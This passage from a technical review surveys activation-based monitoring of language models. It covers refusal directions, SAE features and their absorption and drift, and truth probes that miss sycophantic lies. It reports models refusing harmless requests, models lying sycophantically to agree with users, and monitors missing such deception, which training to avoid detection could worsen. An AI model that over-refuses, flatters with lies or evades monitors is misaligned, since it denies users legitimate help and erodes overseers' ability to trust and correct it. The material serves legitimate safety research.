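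The opposite mismatch occurs when the model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A harmfulness detector should give this request a low score, and a refusal detector should give it a high one. The low score is correct for a misuse alarm, where a high score would be a false positive, but only the high score helps someone measure how often the model refuses legitimate questions.

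The number of mismatched requests depends heavily on how developers trained the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught the base version of Gemma 2 9B to refuse in three ways: by imitating example replies, by imitating replies preceded by reasoning about safety, and by preference training on pairs of better and worse replies.

| Training method | Harmless but alarming requests refused | Jailbreak attempts that got a harmful answer |
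|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 0.8% | 38.6% |
| Preference training | 31.6% | 3.4% |

A refusal detector that never made a mistake would still miss at least 44.2% of the jailbreak attempts on the first model and at least 3.4% on the third if it were used as a misuse alarm. Retraining the model could therefore greatly change the alarm's recall even if the detector remained as accurate about refusal as before. A test set of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones would not reveal this, because a refusal detector and a harmfulness detector could both score perfectly on it.

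A refusal detector can also be applied too early in a reasoning model. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that portrayed a harmless request as harmful, and GPT-OSS then refused in all seven cases tried. Its decision at the end of the prompt was evidently not final, so a detector applied there could miss a refusal that arises a few sentences later.

### Refusals of different kinds

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories. Six cover safety or content policy, two cover things the model can't do, two cover questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and one covers harmless requests refused by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close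 to perpendicular.

The researchers then added each direction to the activations while the model was replying. All 11 produced refusals, but in different styles:

| Requests that supplied the direction | What the resulting refusals emphasized |
|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | That the model is not human |
| Incomplete questions | Terse confusion |
| Questions with no definite answer, or tasks beyond the model's abilities | Impossibility or lack of agency |
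| Hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and professional advice | Moral judgments or professional disclaimers |
| General harmful requests, and harmless ones refused by mistake | Safety, illegality or harm |

A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions doesn't by itself show that the categories have anything in common beyond being different from ordinary requests. Ten of the directions start from the same set of harmless prompts. If those prompts and two refusal categories formed three groups equally far apart, the two directions would be 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of exactly 0.5. The researchers' sparse autoencoders give better evidence of a common part, because a small core of features was active across categories, alongside a longer list specific to particular styles or topics.

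*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compares the activation directions for two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. One direction separates harmful requests from neutral questions. The other separates questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", from the same neutral questions. The cosine between the two directions is 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees. A classifier trained directly on the two kinds of refused request also distinguished them perfectly on held-out prompts, so the shared neutral questions don't explain the separation.

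When the researchers added a harmful-request direction to questions about the model, it kept refusing but changed its explanation. Words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size produced at most 2.16. The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect.

Khindkar and Povarova interpret the single direction of 2024 as a mixture of such parts. Recomputed on their prompts, it had a cosine of 0.68 with their harmful-request direction and 0.24 with their direction for questions about the model. The first cosine is below 1 only because of the fitting method, since both directions come from the same harmful and neutral prompts. With ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, many directions separate the training examples perfectly. The 0.24 is low even compared with 0.68, but a larger set of prompts could change it considerably.

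### Whether one direction is good enough for monitoring

Someone running a monitor could reasonably argue that a single direction still predicts refusal even if refusal has a finer structure, and there is good evidence for this. Steering along any of Joad's 11 directions raised refusals in much the same way, and a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories influenced every kind of refusal in all three models tested. Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions were more consistent across risk categories than harmfulness directions.

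Most of this evidence, however, comes from steering, which shows that a direction can cause refusal. It doesn't show that every kind of refusal scores highly along that direction, which a monitor reading it requires. Joad and colleagues found that models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety even without the safety direction, so those refusals evidently depend on something else as well.

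We can use the earlier picture of round clouds of points to estimate how much worse a monitor performs. Suppose a probe trained on one category of refusal separates it from harmless requests with a d′ of 5. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, it catches 99.6% of those refusals. If another category is equally distinct from harmless requests, but along a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the probe, d′ along the probe falls to 2.5. The AUC is still 0.96, but recall drops to 57%. At a cosine of 0.24, the AUC is 0.80 and recall is 13%.

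One direction is therefore probably enough to estimate how often a model refuses, provided its training data covers the kinds of refusal that matter. A direction trained only on harmful requests is a doubtful choice, even if its AUC is good. Training on more kinds of refusal would not make a refusal detector a good misuse alarm, because an alarm is most needed when the model doesn't refuse a harmful request.

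### How training moves the direction

Fine-tuning can move the refusal direction even when it isn't meant to change how the model refuses. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and general dialogue, and recomputed the direction during training. It kept drifting from its original position over ten passes through the data, and changed most sharply early on, even within the first pass. Drift tended to increase with depth in the Llama models and was greatest in the middle layers of Qwen2, but the direction moved substantially in the deep layers of all three.

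The researchers then added a penalty that kept the activations' projections onto the original direction close to their starting values. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, which suggests that the drift contributes to that loss.

The measured drift may partly reflect a change in what the direction represents. The method always compares harmful with harmless prompts, but if the tuned model has started answering harmful ones, the comparison contains less refusal than before. When Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a few harmful examples in *RefusalGuard*, harmful prompts projected less strongly onto the original refusal directions. In a separate measurement, directions recomputed from the tuned model moved away from the originals. Refitting a monitor could correct for this movement but could not recover a refusal signal that the model no longer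 produces. Zhao and colleagues report that similar training had little effect on either the harmfulness or the refusal signal in their models. The two studies therefore disagree about refusal, but the harmfulness result favours a detector that reads the request.

Turning a base model into a chat model can change the refusal direction almost completely. For Llama-3.1-8B, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found very low cosine similarity between the base model's refusal direction and those of two chat models made from it, although the direction for true and false statements stayed much the same. Adding the official chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse 100% of harmless prompts, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The other chat model, which was trained only by imitation, refused 85% with the base direction added. Adding that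 model's refusal direction to the official chat model made it refuse 98%.

Reblitz-Richardson obtained a similar result on OLMo-3, an open model. The chat model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, an angle of about 81 degrees. Repeated estimates of each direction agreed almost perfectly, so noise doesn't explain the low cosine. The direction Tsatsos measured between safe and unsafe prompts turned far less in successor models. The models and methods differ, but we would expect this difference if models learn to recognize harm mostly from ordinary text and learn to refuse mostly in post-training.

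The post-training method also affects the refusal direction. In all three model families that Nguyen and colleagues studied, imitation and preference training produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. The components responsible also changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest effect after plain imitation came from one attention head, which moves information between tokens. After training with reasoning, it came from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After preference training, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks.

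A monitor on the residual stream reads the sum of all these outputs, so a change in which component contributes most affects the monitor only if the sum changes. The sum apparently did change in Llama and Qwen3. After imitation or preference training, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, relative to activation size, peaked somewhere between layers 22 and 30. After training with reasoning, this distance rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. The best layer for a refusal monitor on one version of a model may therefore be a poor choice on another, even if the monitor's owner refits the probe.

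The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because preference training used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. The refusal labels were somewhat unstable too. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same preference-trained Gemma twice with matched settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered. A refusal monitor's results could therefore change by a few percentage points after an update because of the labels alone.

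## Sparse-autoencoder features as detectors

A probe can detect only a category that somebody has labelled, and for both deception and refusal the first labels missed important subtypes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features without labels, so it may already have a feature for a subtype nobody thought to look for. Many features also come with readable descriptions, whereas a probe is a list of weights. These are good reasons to try SAE features as monitors, but SAE training leaves gaps in what the features detect, and their descriptions don't show where those gaps are.

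### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation a into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation of the activation, â:

f = σ(W_enc·a + b_enc)

â = W_dec·f + b_dec

σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too, so most features are exactly zero on any given token. A feature fires on a token when its value is not zero. Each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Dictionaries usually have many more features than the activations have numbers. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, includes some with about a million features for activations of 3,584 numbers.

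Before σ is applied, a feature's strength is w·a + b, the same formula as a linear probe's score. A single SAE feature is therefore a linear probe whose direction was learned without labels.

That training minimizes a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ·(sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes total feature strength, and λ sets the balance between them. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features for each token. In both cases, sparsity is essential because, with more features than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to reconstruct an activation perfectly, and the preference for few active features selects one of them. Researchers hope that the reconstruction with the fewest active features uses the same concepts as the model, but the loss doesn't require a feature to fire on every case that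 a person would put under its label.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, as in the earlier weekday example, becomes more common as a dictionary grows. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple example in a Gemma Scope dictionary, where one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with an uppercase "L". Together they detect the letter much better than either does alone. A monitor's owner can repair this kind of split by watching both features, if they know both exist.

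Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature does not fire on some cases it should cover, and a narrower feature fires instead. The general feature still looks right to anyone who reads its top-activating examples, because the missed cases are not among them.

Chanin and colleagues discovered this with a spelling task, where the right answer for every word is easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", took the activation at the word in question, and trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter. They then found the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe. No SAE's features performed as well as the probes. Features in the sparser SAEs tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, while those in the less sparse SAEs tended to catch more words but fire wrongly more often.

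In one dictionary, the feature for "starts with S" did fairly well overall but didn't fire on the word "short". A feature for "short" itself fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the main feature normally would.

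The researchers checked whether the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature. Removing the feature's contribution from the activation sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of the feature, the same test had no significant effect, so the "short" feature had evidently absorbed the spelling information.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so a larger dictionary can make a monitor worse. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it counts a case only when the main features don't activate at all and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to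 a different token.

### Why absorption lowers the training loss

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption can lower the loss whenever one concept contains another, so its presence doesn't mean that training went wrong. Suppose the model represents a parent concept and a child concept as perpendicular unit vectors p and c, and the parent is present whenever the child is. The activation is p when only the parent is present and p + c when both are.

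The proof considers a family of SAEs in which δ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the amount of absorption:

| Feature | Encoder direction | Vector added by the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | p − δc | p |
| Child | c | c + δp |

When only the parent is present, the parent feature has strength 1 and the child feature has strength 0, so the reconstruction is p. When both are present, the parent feature's strength is (p − δc)·(p + c) = 1 − δ, and the child feature's is 1. The reconstruction is then

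(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is perfect for every value of δ. But the average total strength is

P(both)·(2 − δ) + P(parent only)

which falls as δ rises. It is lowest at δ = 1, where the parent feature is silent whenever the child is present.

This version of the proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer as it absorbs more of the parent, but many SAEs fix the length of every decoder vector at 1. With the length fixed, the child feature needs a strength of √2 (about 1.41) to reconstruct p + c on its own. This is still less than the total strength of 2 without absorption, so the incentive for absorption remains.

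Training finds this solution in practice. Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four known concepts and trained a four-feature SAE on them. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept could occur only alongside a second, more general concept, the feature for the first absorbed the second, and the two unrelated features were unaffected.

Now suppose a monitor reads an SAE feature labelled "deception", and the same dictionary has a feature for sycophantic lies. Of 1,000 replies, 100 are deceptive, and 30 of those are sycophantic lies:

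| Replies | Number | Features active in each, without absorption | Features active in each, with full absorption | "Deception" feature after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic lies | 30 | 2 | 1 | Silent |
| Other deception | 70 | 1 | 1 | Fires |
| Honest | 900 | 0 | 0 | Silent |

Counting only these two features, the SAE needs 130 activations without absorption (30 × 2 + 70) and 100 with it. Training favours absorption because it gives an equally good reconstruction with fewer activations. But the monitor then misses every sycophantic lie, and its recall falls from 100% to 70%. Its false-positive rate stays at zero, so checking its alarms would not reveal the problem.

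Sometimes the parent feature still fires, but weakly. Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent concept vary, and its feature fired at 1.00 when the parent was present alone but at only 0.22 when the child was also present. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss all the cases that included the child.

An ordinary probe avoids this problem if its direction is p, because it gives p and p + c the same score of 1. The information is still in the activation, and absorption affects only how the SAE divides it among features. Monitoring both features would also recover the missing cases, but this requires knowing which narrower features have absorbed the general one, and a broad concept could have many of them.

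The spelling experiments can't show how often this happens to safety concepts. The proof also assumes that the model has a general direction present in every subtype, and whether it does is still an open question for some kinds of deception. But if such a direction exists, deception and its subtypes have the kind of relationship that leads to absorption.

### How SAE detectors compare with probes

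Even without absorption, one feature would rarely be enough to detect a concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for tense, voice, sentiment and subject. Most SAE features responded to only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier's performance generally kept improving until it used about ten features. Probes trained on the labels identified the concepts substantially better than the best single features, except when two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data.

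It is therefore fairer to compare an ordinary probe with a small classifier that combines several SAE features. There was some reason to expect such a classifier to work well, because if the features correspond to real concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training set.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features as detectors on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they selected the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained logistic regression on those. They compared these classifiers with five kinds trained on the raw activations.

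To avoid picking winners after seeing the test results, the study chose the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then measured it on separate test data. It did this once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, SAE classifiers did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. They also brought no average improvement when training data was scarce or one class was rare. They didn't beat logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse than it when the test text differed in kind from the training text.

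An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE features had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain this advantage. The Anthropic study took each feature's highest value over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, their SAE classifiers outperformed the ordinary probe on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, up from 2.2% when the classifiers used only the last token. But when they also let the ordinary probe learn which tokens to use, the figure fell to 8.7%.

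Google DeepMind had a similar experience with a task much closer to monitoring. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors for harmful intent on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a request harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply, so the target was harmfulness rather than refusal. The test set included prompts from new sources, two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a passage in capital letters.

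An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on this test set. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. Combinations of about 20 features could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where they were expected to have the advantage. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

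Part of the problem is that the SAE discards relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, performance on the unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower than with the original activations, although the difference on the training data was less than 0.001. They also suspect that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE might not have a convenient feature for it. The team reduced its work on SAEs because of these and other findings.

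SAEs did help researchers find mistakes in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful and harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before training the final detectors, so the ordinary probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar flaws in public datasets, but could also find them by examining the text that an ordinary probe scored highest.

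### Attempts to repair the dictionary

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced Matryoshka SAEs in December 2024, partly to reduce absorption. The dictionary contains smaller, nested dictionaries, and each has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features, which pushes general concepts into the smallest one.

In the example of p and c, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent feature but not the child. If the parent feature is silent when both concepts are present, that dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the parent feature fires, the error is only 1. Keeping the parent feature silent still reduces feature strength, but it now makes the reconstruction worse.

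Smith and colleagues considered Matryoshka SAEs a promising sign and thought they had made substantial progress on absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found that newer designs were only slightly better, by a margin that was not statistically significant. These assessments are compatible because a classifier that can use 16 features can include both the general feature and some of the narrow ones that absorb it, so it gains less from reduced absorption than a monitor that reads one named feature.

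In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations made from known features, so they could check how many the SAEs found. In the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, but the result shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has the right features. This also matters for model updates, because the first studies of whether a dictionary still works on a new model mostly measured reconstruction.

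An ordinary probe is the better default for a category that someone can already label. SAE features are more useful for finding categories to label.

### The same dictionary on a changed model

To see what a model update does to features, researchers need to keep the SAE's dictionary fixed, because training a new SAE, or even continuing to train the old one, can change the features by itself. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measures this effect by continuing to train the SAE on activations from an unchanged model. Any change in the features must then come from the additional training.

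Early results with fixed dictionaries were encouraging. In *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on base models and used them to reconstruct the activations of the corresponding chat models. On Mistral-7B, replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions harmed its text prediction barely more than using reconstructions from an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The method also worked on a small Qwen model but failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, which had an unusually large difference between its base and chat weights.

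Even on the successful models, the SAEs reconstructed some tokens very badly, particularly the start-of-text marker. These made up less than 1% of tokens, and the researchers excluded them from most comparisons. They could fix the problem by training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training a new one. However, they had not yet studied how many individual features stayed the same, which the owner of a feature-based monitor needs to know.

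*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) examined individual features in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The base SAEs again reconstructed chat activations fairly well, with a loss of roughly 7 to 9%. But on the tokens whose activations differed most when both models processed the same text, many of the active features differed between the models. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5.

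Each SAE allowed 100 active features per token, so a ratio of 0.5 means that about 67 of the 100 were the same, and a ratio of 0.1 means only about 18 were. These figures apply to the 13 to 17% of tokens that had changed most, and the overlap on other tokens was presumably higher. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call "feature drift". A feature's direction in the dictionary stays the same, but different text now activates it.

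Harmful prompts provide the most relevant example for monitoring. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, separately for the base and chat models. Only five features were on both lists. The chat model's features also had a much larger effect on whether it refused than the base model's features did.

A harmful-prompt monitor built from the base model's list would therefore include few of the features that respond most in the chat model. The other 59 features on that list may still respond to harmful prompts, but less strongly than the features that replaced them at the top. The two lists also aren't fully comparable, because the researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template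 reflect whether the model will refuse more than they reflect whether the request is harmful. The lists may therefore differ partly because one detects refusal and the other detects harm, rather than because the model's representation of harmful requests changed.

### Following features through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A change that looks small in the activations can look much larger in the features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, one each on logical inference, mathematics, safety and tool use, and read them with SAEs made for the original. These are the average cosines between the old and new models' values on the same text, for three of the tasks:

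| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them, which can easily be enough to push individual features above or below their firing thresholds. A random change of the same size would also flip some features, so the drop to 0.557 doesn't show that the model's concepts changed that much. But it does show that a high cosine between old and new activations doesn't guarantee that a monitor that reads SAE features will still work, especially in late layers.

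*DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words. It found that SAEs trained on the base model also worked on the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features. Chopra also found that some features with no obvious connection to the training task changed consistently across different tasks. A monitor's owner therefore has to check the particular features the monitor uses, even if its concept seems unrelated to the training task.

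Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for good answers, produced a smaller change in one study. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters through 13 stages of training on mathematics. About ten features accounted for most of the change. Those that strengthened mainly concerned presentation, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical symbols, while features for the objects and units in a problem weakened. The largest change in any feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

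This is only limited reassurance for monitoring. Du and colleagues made the stages comparable by training one SAE on activations from the original model and all the later stages together, then keeping it fixed. A monitor's owner normally has an SAE that was not trained on the updated model's activations. The model's further training was also short and limited to mathematics. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for pleasing users or avoiding detection could change quite different features.

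### What a feature's label is worth after an update

A feature's label is usually a language model's summary of text on which the feature fired, and it can be wrong even before an update. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature labelled as names of researchers and scientific authors in fact identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989. A label can also be accurate but omit the cases a feature misses. A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms reached an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

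After an update, the label still describes what the feature's direction meant in the old model. Tests are needed to check whether the same kind of text still activates that direction. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports an encouraging case, in which a model learned to solve school mathematics problems through a small set of added weights while features kept the same positions in the dictionary and, as far as the researchers could tell, the same concepts. However, the labels were imprecise. A language model asked to match each description to one of five pieces of text succeeded 37 to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

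Feature meanings can change much more over a model's entire initial training. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of SAEs on successive versions of small models, starting each SAE from the previous one. Some numbered features kept their meaning, some switched to a different word or a broader concept, and some became coherent only gradually. Feature directions kept moving even after the features' meanings had settled. Some of this movement may come from retraining the SAE, but having the same number in two successive dictionaries clearly doesn't establish that a feature still detects the same thing.

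Retraining the dictionary on the new model doesn't restore the labels either. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output, uses a simplified mathematical model of an SAE to explain why. If an update moves the part of activation space that matters for reconstruction, a frozen dictionary becomes less accurate, and adapting it can remove the error. But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the individual features are organized as they were. The adapted dictionary could have split or absorbed the feature that a monitor relies on, so the monitor's owner should treat the labels as new guesses.

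A *crosscoder*, an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for two models together, gives a more direct comparison. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the standard design, which encodes both models' activations for the same text into one list of feature strengths, then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder. Every feature therefore has one decoder vector for the old model and one for the new. If the vectors are about equally long, both models use the feature. If one is close to zero, probably only the other model uses it. Two long vectors that point in different directions suggest that both models represent the concept, but differently, so a monitor would need a new direction rather than a new definition of the concept.

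A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a concept that both models have look unique to one of them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses this problem. As a result of it, someone might conclude that fine-tuning had created a new kind of deception when the base model already represented it.

Developers could instead try to keep important features stable during the update. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen SAE to measure how much each feature's strength changes on a chosen set of text, then uses that measure to constrain fine-tuning. This resembles the penalty that kept the refusal direction in place, but applies to individual features. It protects a feature only on text like the chosen set, so the set needs to include sycophantic lies if a monitor has to catch them.

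## Truth probes after post-training moves sycophantic lying apart

An SAE's general feature can miss sycophantic lies even if the language model never changes. Post-training can also change how the model represents those lies. The best evidence is Ying and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models. This is the closest anyone has come to observing a concept split as a model changes from one version to the next, although the concept had already partly split in the base models.

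The study tests Ying and colleagues' *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis*. Researchers had disagreed about whether a model has one general direction for truth or a separate direction for each kind of statement. According to the hypothesis, it has both, as well as directions shared by only some kinds of statement. A probe trained on one kind picks up a mixture of these directions, and the mixture determines which other kinds the probe works on.

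### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The researchers collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions (a triangle has three sides), empirical facts (Paris is the capital of France), logic (99 is less than 100), fiction (Peter Pan can fly) and ethics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each kind except ethics, which came from an existing dataset. It made statements false in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting negation.

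To elicit sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model multiple-choice science questions with no other context and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert user, such as a Stanford physics professor who enjoys rock climbing, who preferred a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer for the user's. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same biography and question, but in which the user prefers the answer the model originally gave. Llama-3.3-70B, the chat model in the main experiments, switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was confident or its original answer was correct.

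The model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. It could still succeed by detecting that the user's answer conflicts with the model's own, which isn't quite the same as detecting a lie. Labeling the model's agreement a lie also assumes that it still believes its first answer, but it might sincerely defer to the user, as a person might defer to a Stanford professor on a physics question. The results were much the same with only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, but that doesn't rule out a sincere change of mind.

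The other kind of lie is "expectation-inverted". Every prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply is a true or false statement. The true statements count as lies because the user expects false ones. This definition of lying is strange, but it separates literal truth from doing what the user expects.

In Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on. Probes also transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. But the truth probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

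Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A probe trained on sycophantic lies had an AUC of 0.60 on definitions, and one trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. The second probe was trained with true statements labeled as lies, so if it had learned only literal truth, its AUC on ordinary statements would be close to 0. The 0.28 suggests that it partly learned literal truth, with the sign reversed.

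### The same test on base and chat models

The researchers then repeated the sycophancy test on base models. The truth probes' AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.59 (8 billion parameters) and 0.62 (70 billion) in the chat versions. Post-training therefore removed at least half of the probes' small advantage over guessing.

None of these probes would be much use at a realistic threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold allows 1% false alarms, a probe with an AUC of 0.74 catches about 8% of sycophantic lies, one with 0.62 catches about 3%, and one with 0.59 catches about 2%. Detection was already poor before post-training made it worse, so even someone monitoring the base model would have needed examples of sycophantic lies to catch them.

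A third Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, but the result is less certain outside the Llama family. Two Qwen2.5 models showed it only when the researchers increased the probe's regularization, a penalty that keeps its weights small, from 0.0001 to 1. They had chosen the lower value by tuning on Llama-3.3-70B. There is a reasonable case for stronger regularization, because it discourages a probe from relying on directions along which the activations barely vary. But a finding about how post-training changes Qwen shouldn't depend on this choice.

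Another weakness of the comparison is that each model is tested on lies from its own answers. A base model and a chat model give in to the user on different questions, so part of the difference in AUC could come from the test examples rather than from how the models represent them.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But the same training might cause both independently. They compared only the start and end of post-training, so their results don't show which stage moved the representation.

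### Why training on every kind of lie works

The probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did about as well on each kind as a probe trained specifically for it. A simple example shows how this can happen even when transfer is poor.

Suppose false statements differ from true ones by 1 unit along a shared direction and by 3 units along a direction specific to facts. Sycophantic lies differ from honest answers by 1 unit along the same shared direction and by 3 units along a direction of their own. If activations otherwise vary equally in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1, the best weights are proportional to the average differences in the training data:

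| Probe | Weights (shared, facts, sycophancy) | AUC on facts | AUC on sycophantic lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on facts | (1, 3, 0) | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Trained on both | (2, 3, 3) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shared direction alone | (1, 0, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The facts probe puts most of its weight on the direction specific to facts, because that best classifies its training data. On sycophantic lies, that direction adds only noise, which masks the shared signal. Training on both kinds of lie leads the probe to use all three directions, though it then performs slightly worse on facts. The poor transfer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a direction that works for both.

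In the example, the joint probe succeeds mostly by adding the two specific directions together, so its success doesn't show that the model has one underlying concept of lying. On a third kind of lie, which also differs by 1 unit along the shared direction and 3 along its own, the probe would have an AUC of only 0.62, hardly better than the facts probe's 0.59. Ying and colleagues say that their general directions may also be sums of specific ones. They recommend training on data as diverse as possible but warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss new kinds of deception.

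### Measuring how far apart two probes are

Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide to which probes would transfer. For most pairs it was near zero, even when a probe trained on one kind of statement worked almost perfectly on the other. The researchers got much better predictions from the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. The term aᵀΣb is the covariance between the scores that the two probes give the same test examples. Dividing it by the square roots gives the correlation between those scores, which is the Mahalanobis cosine.

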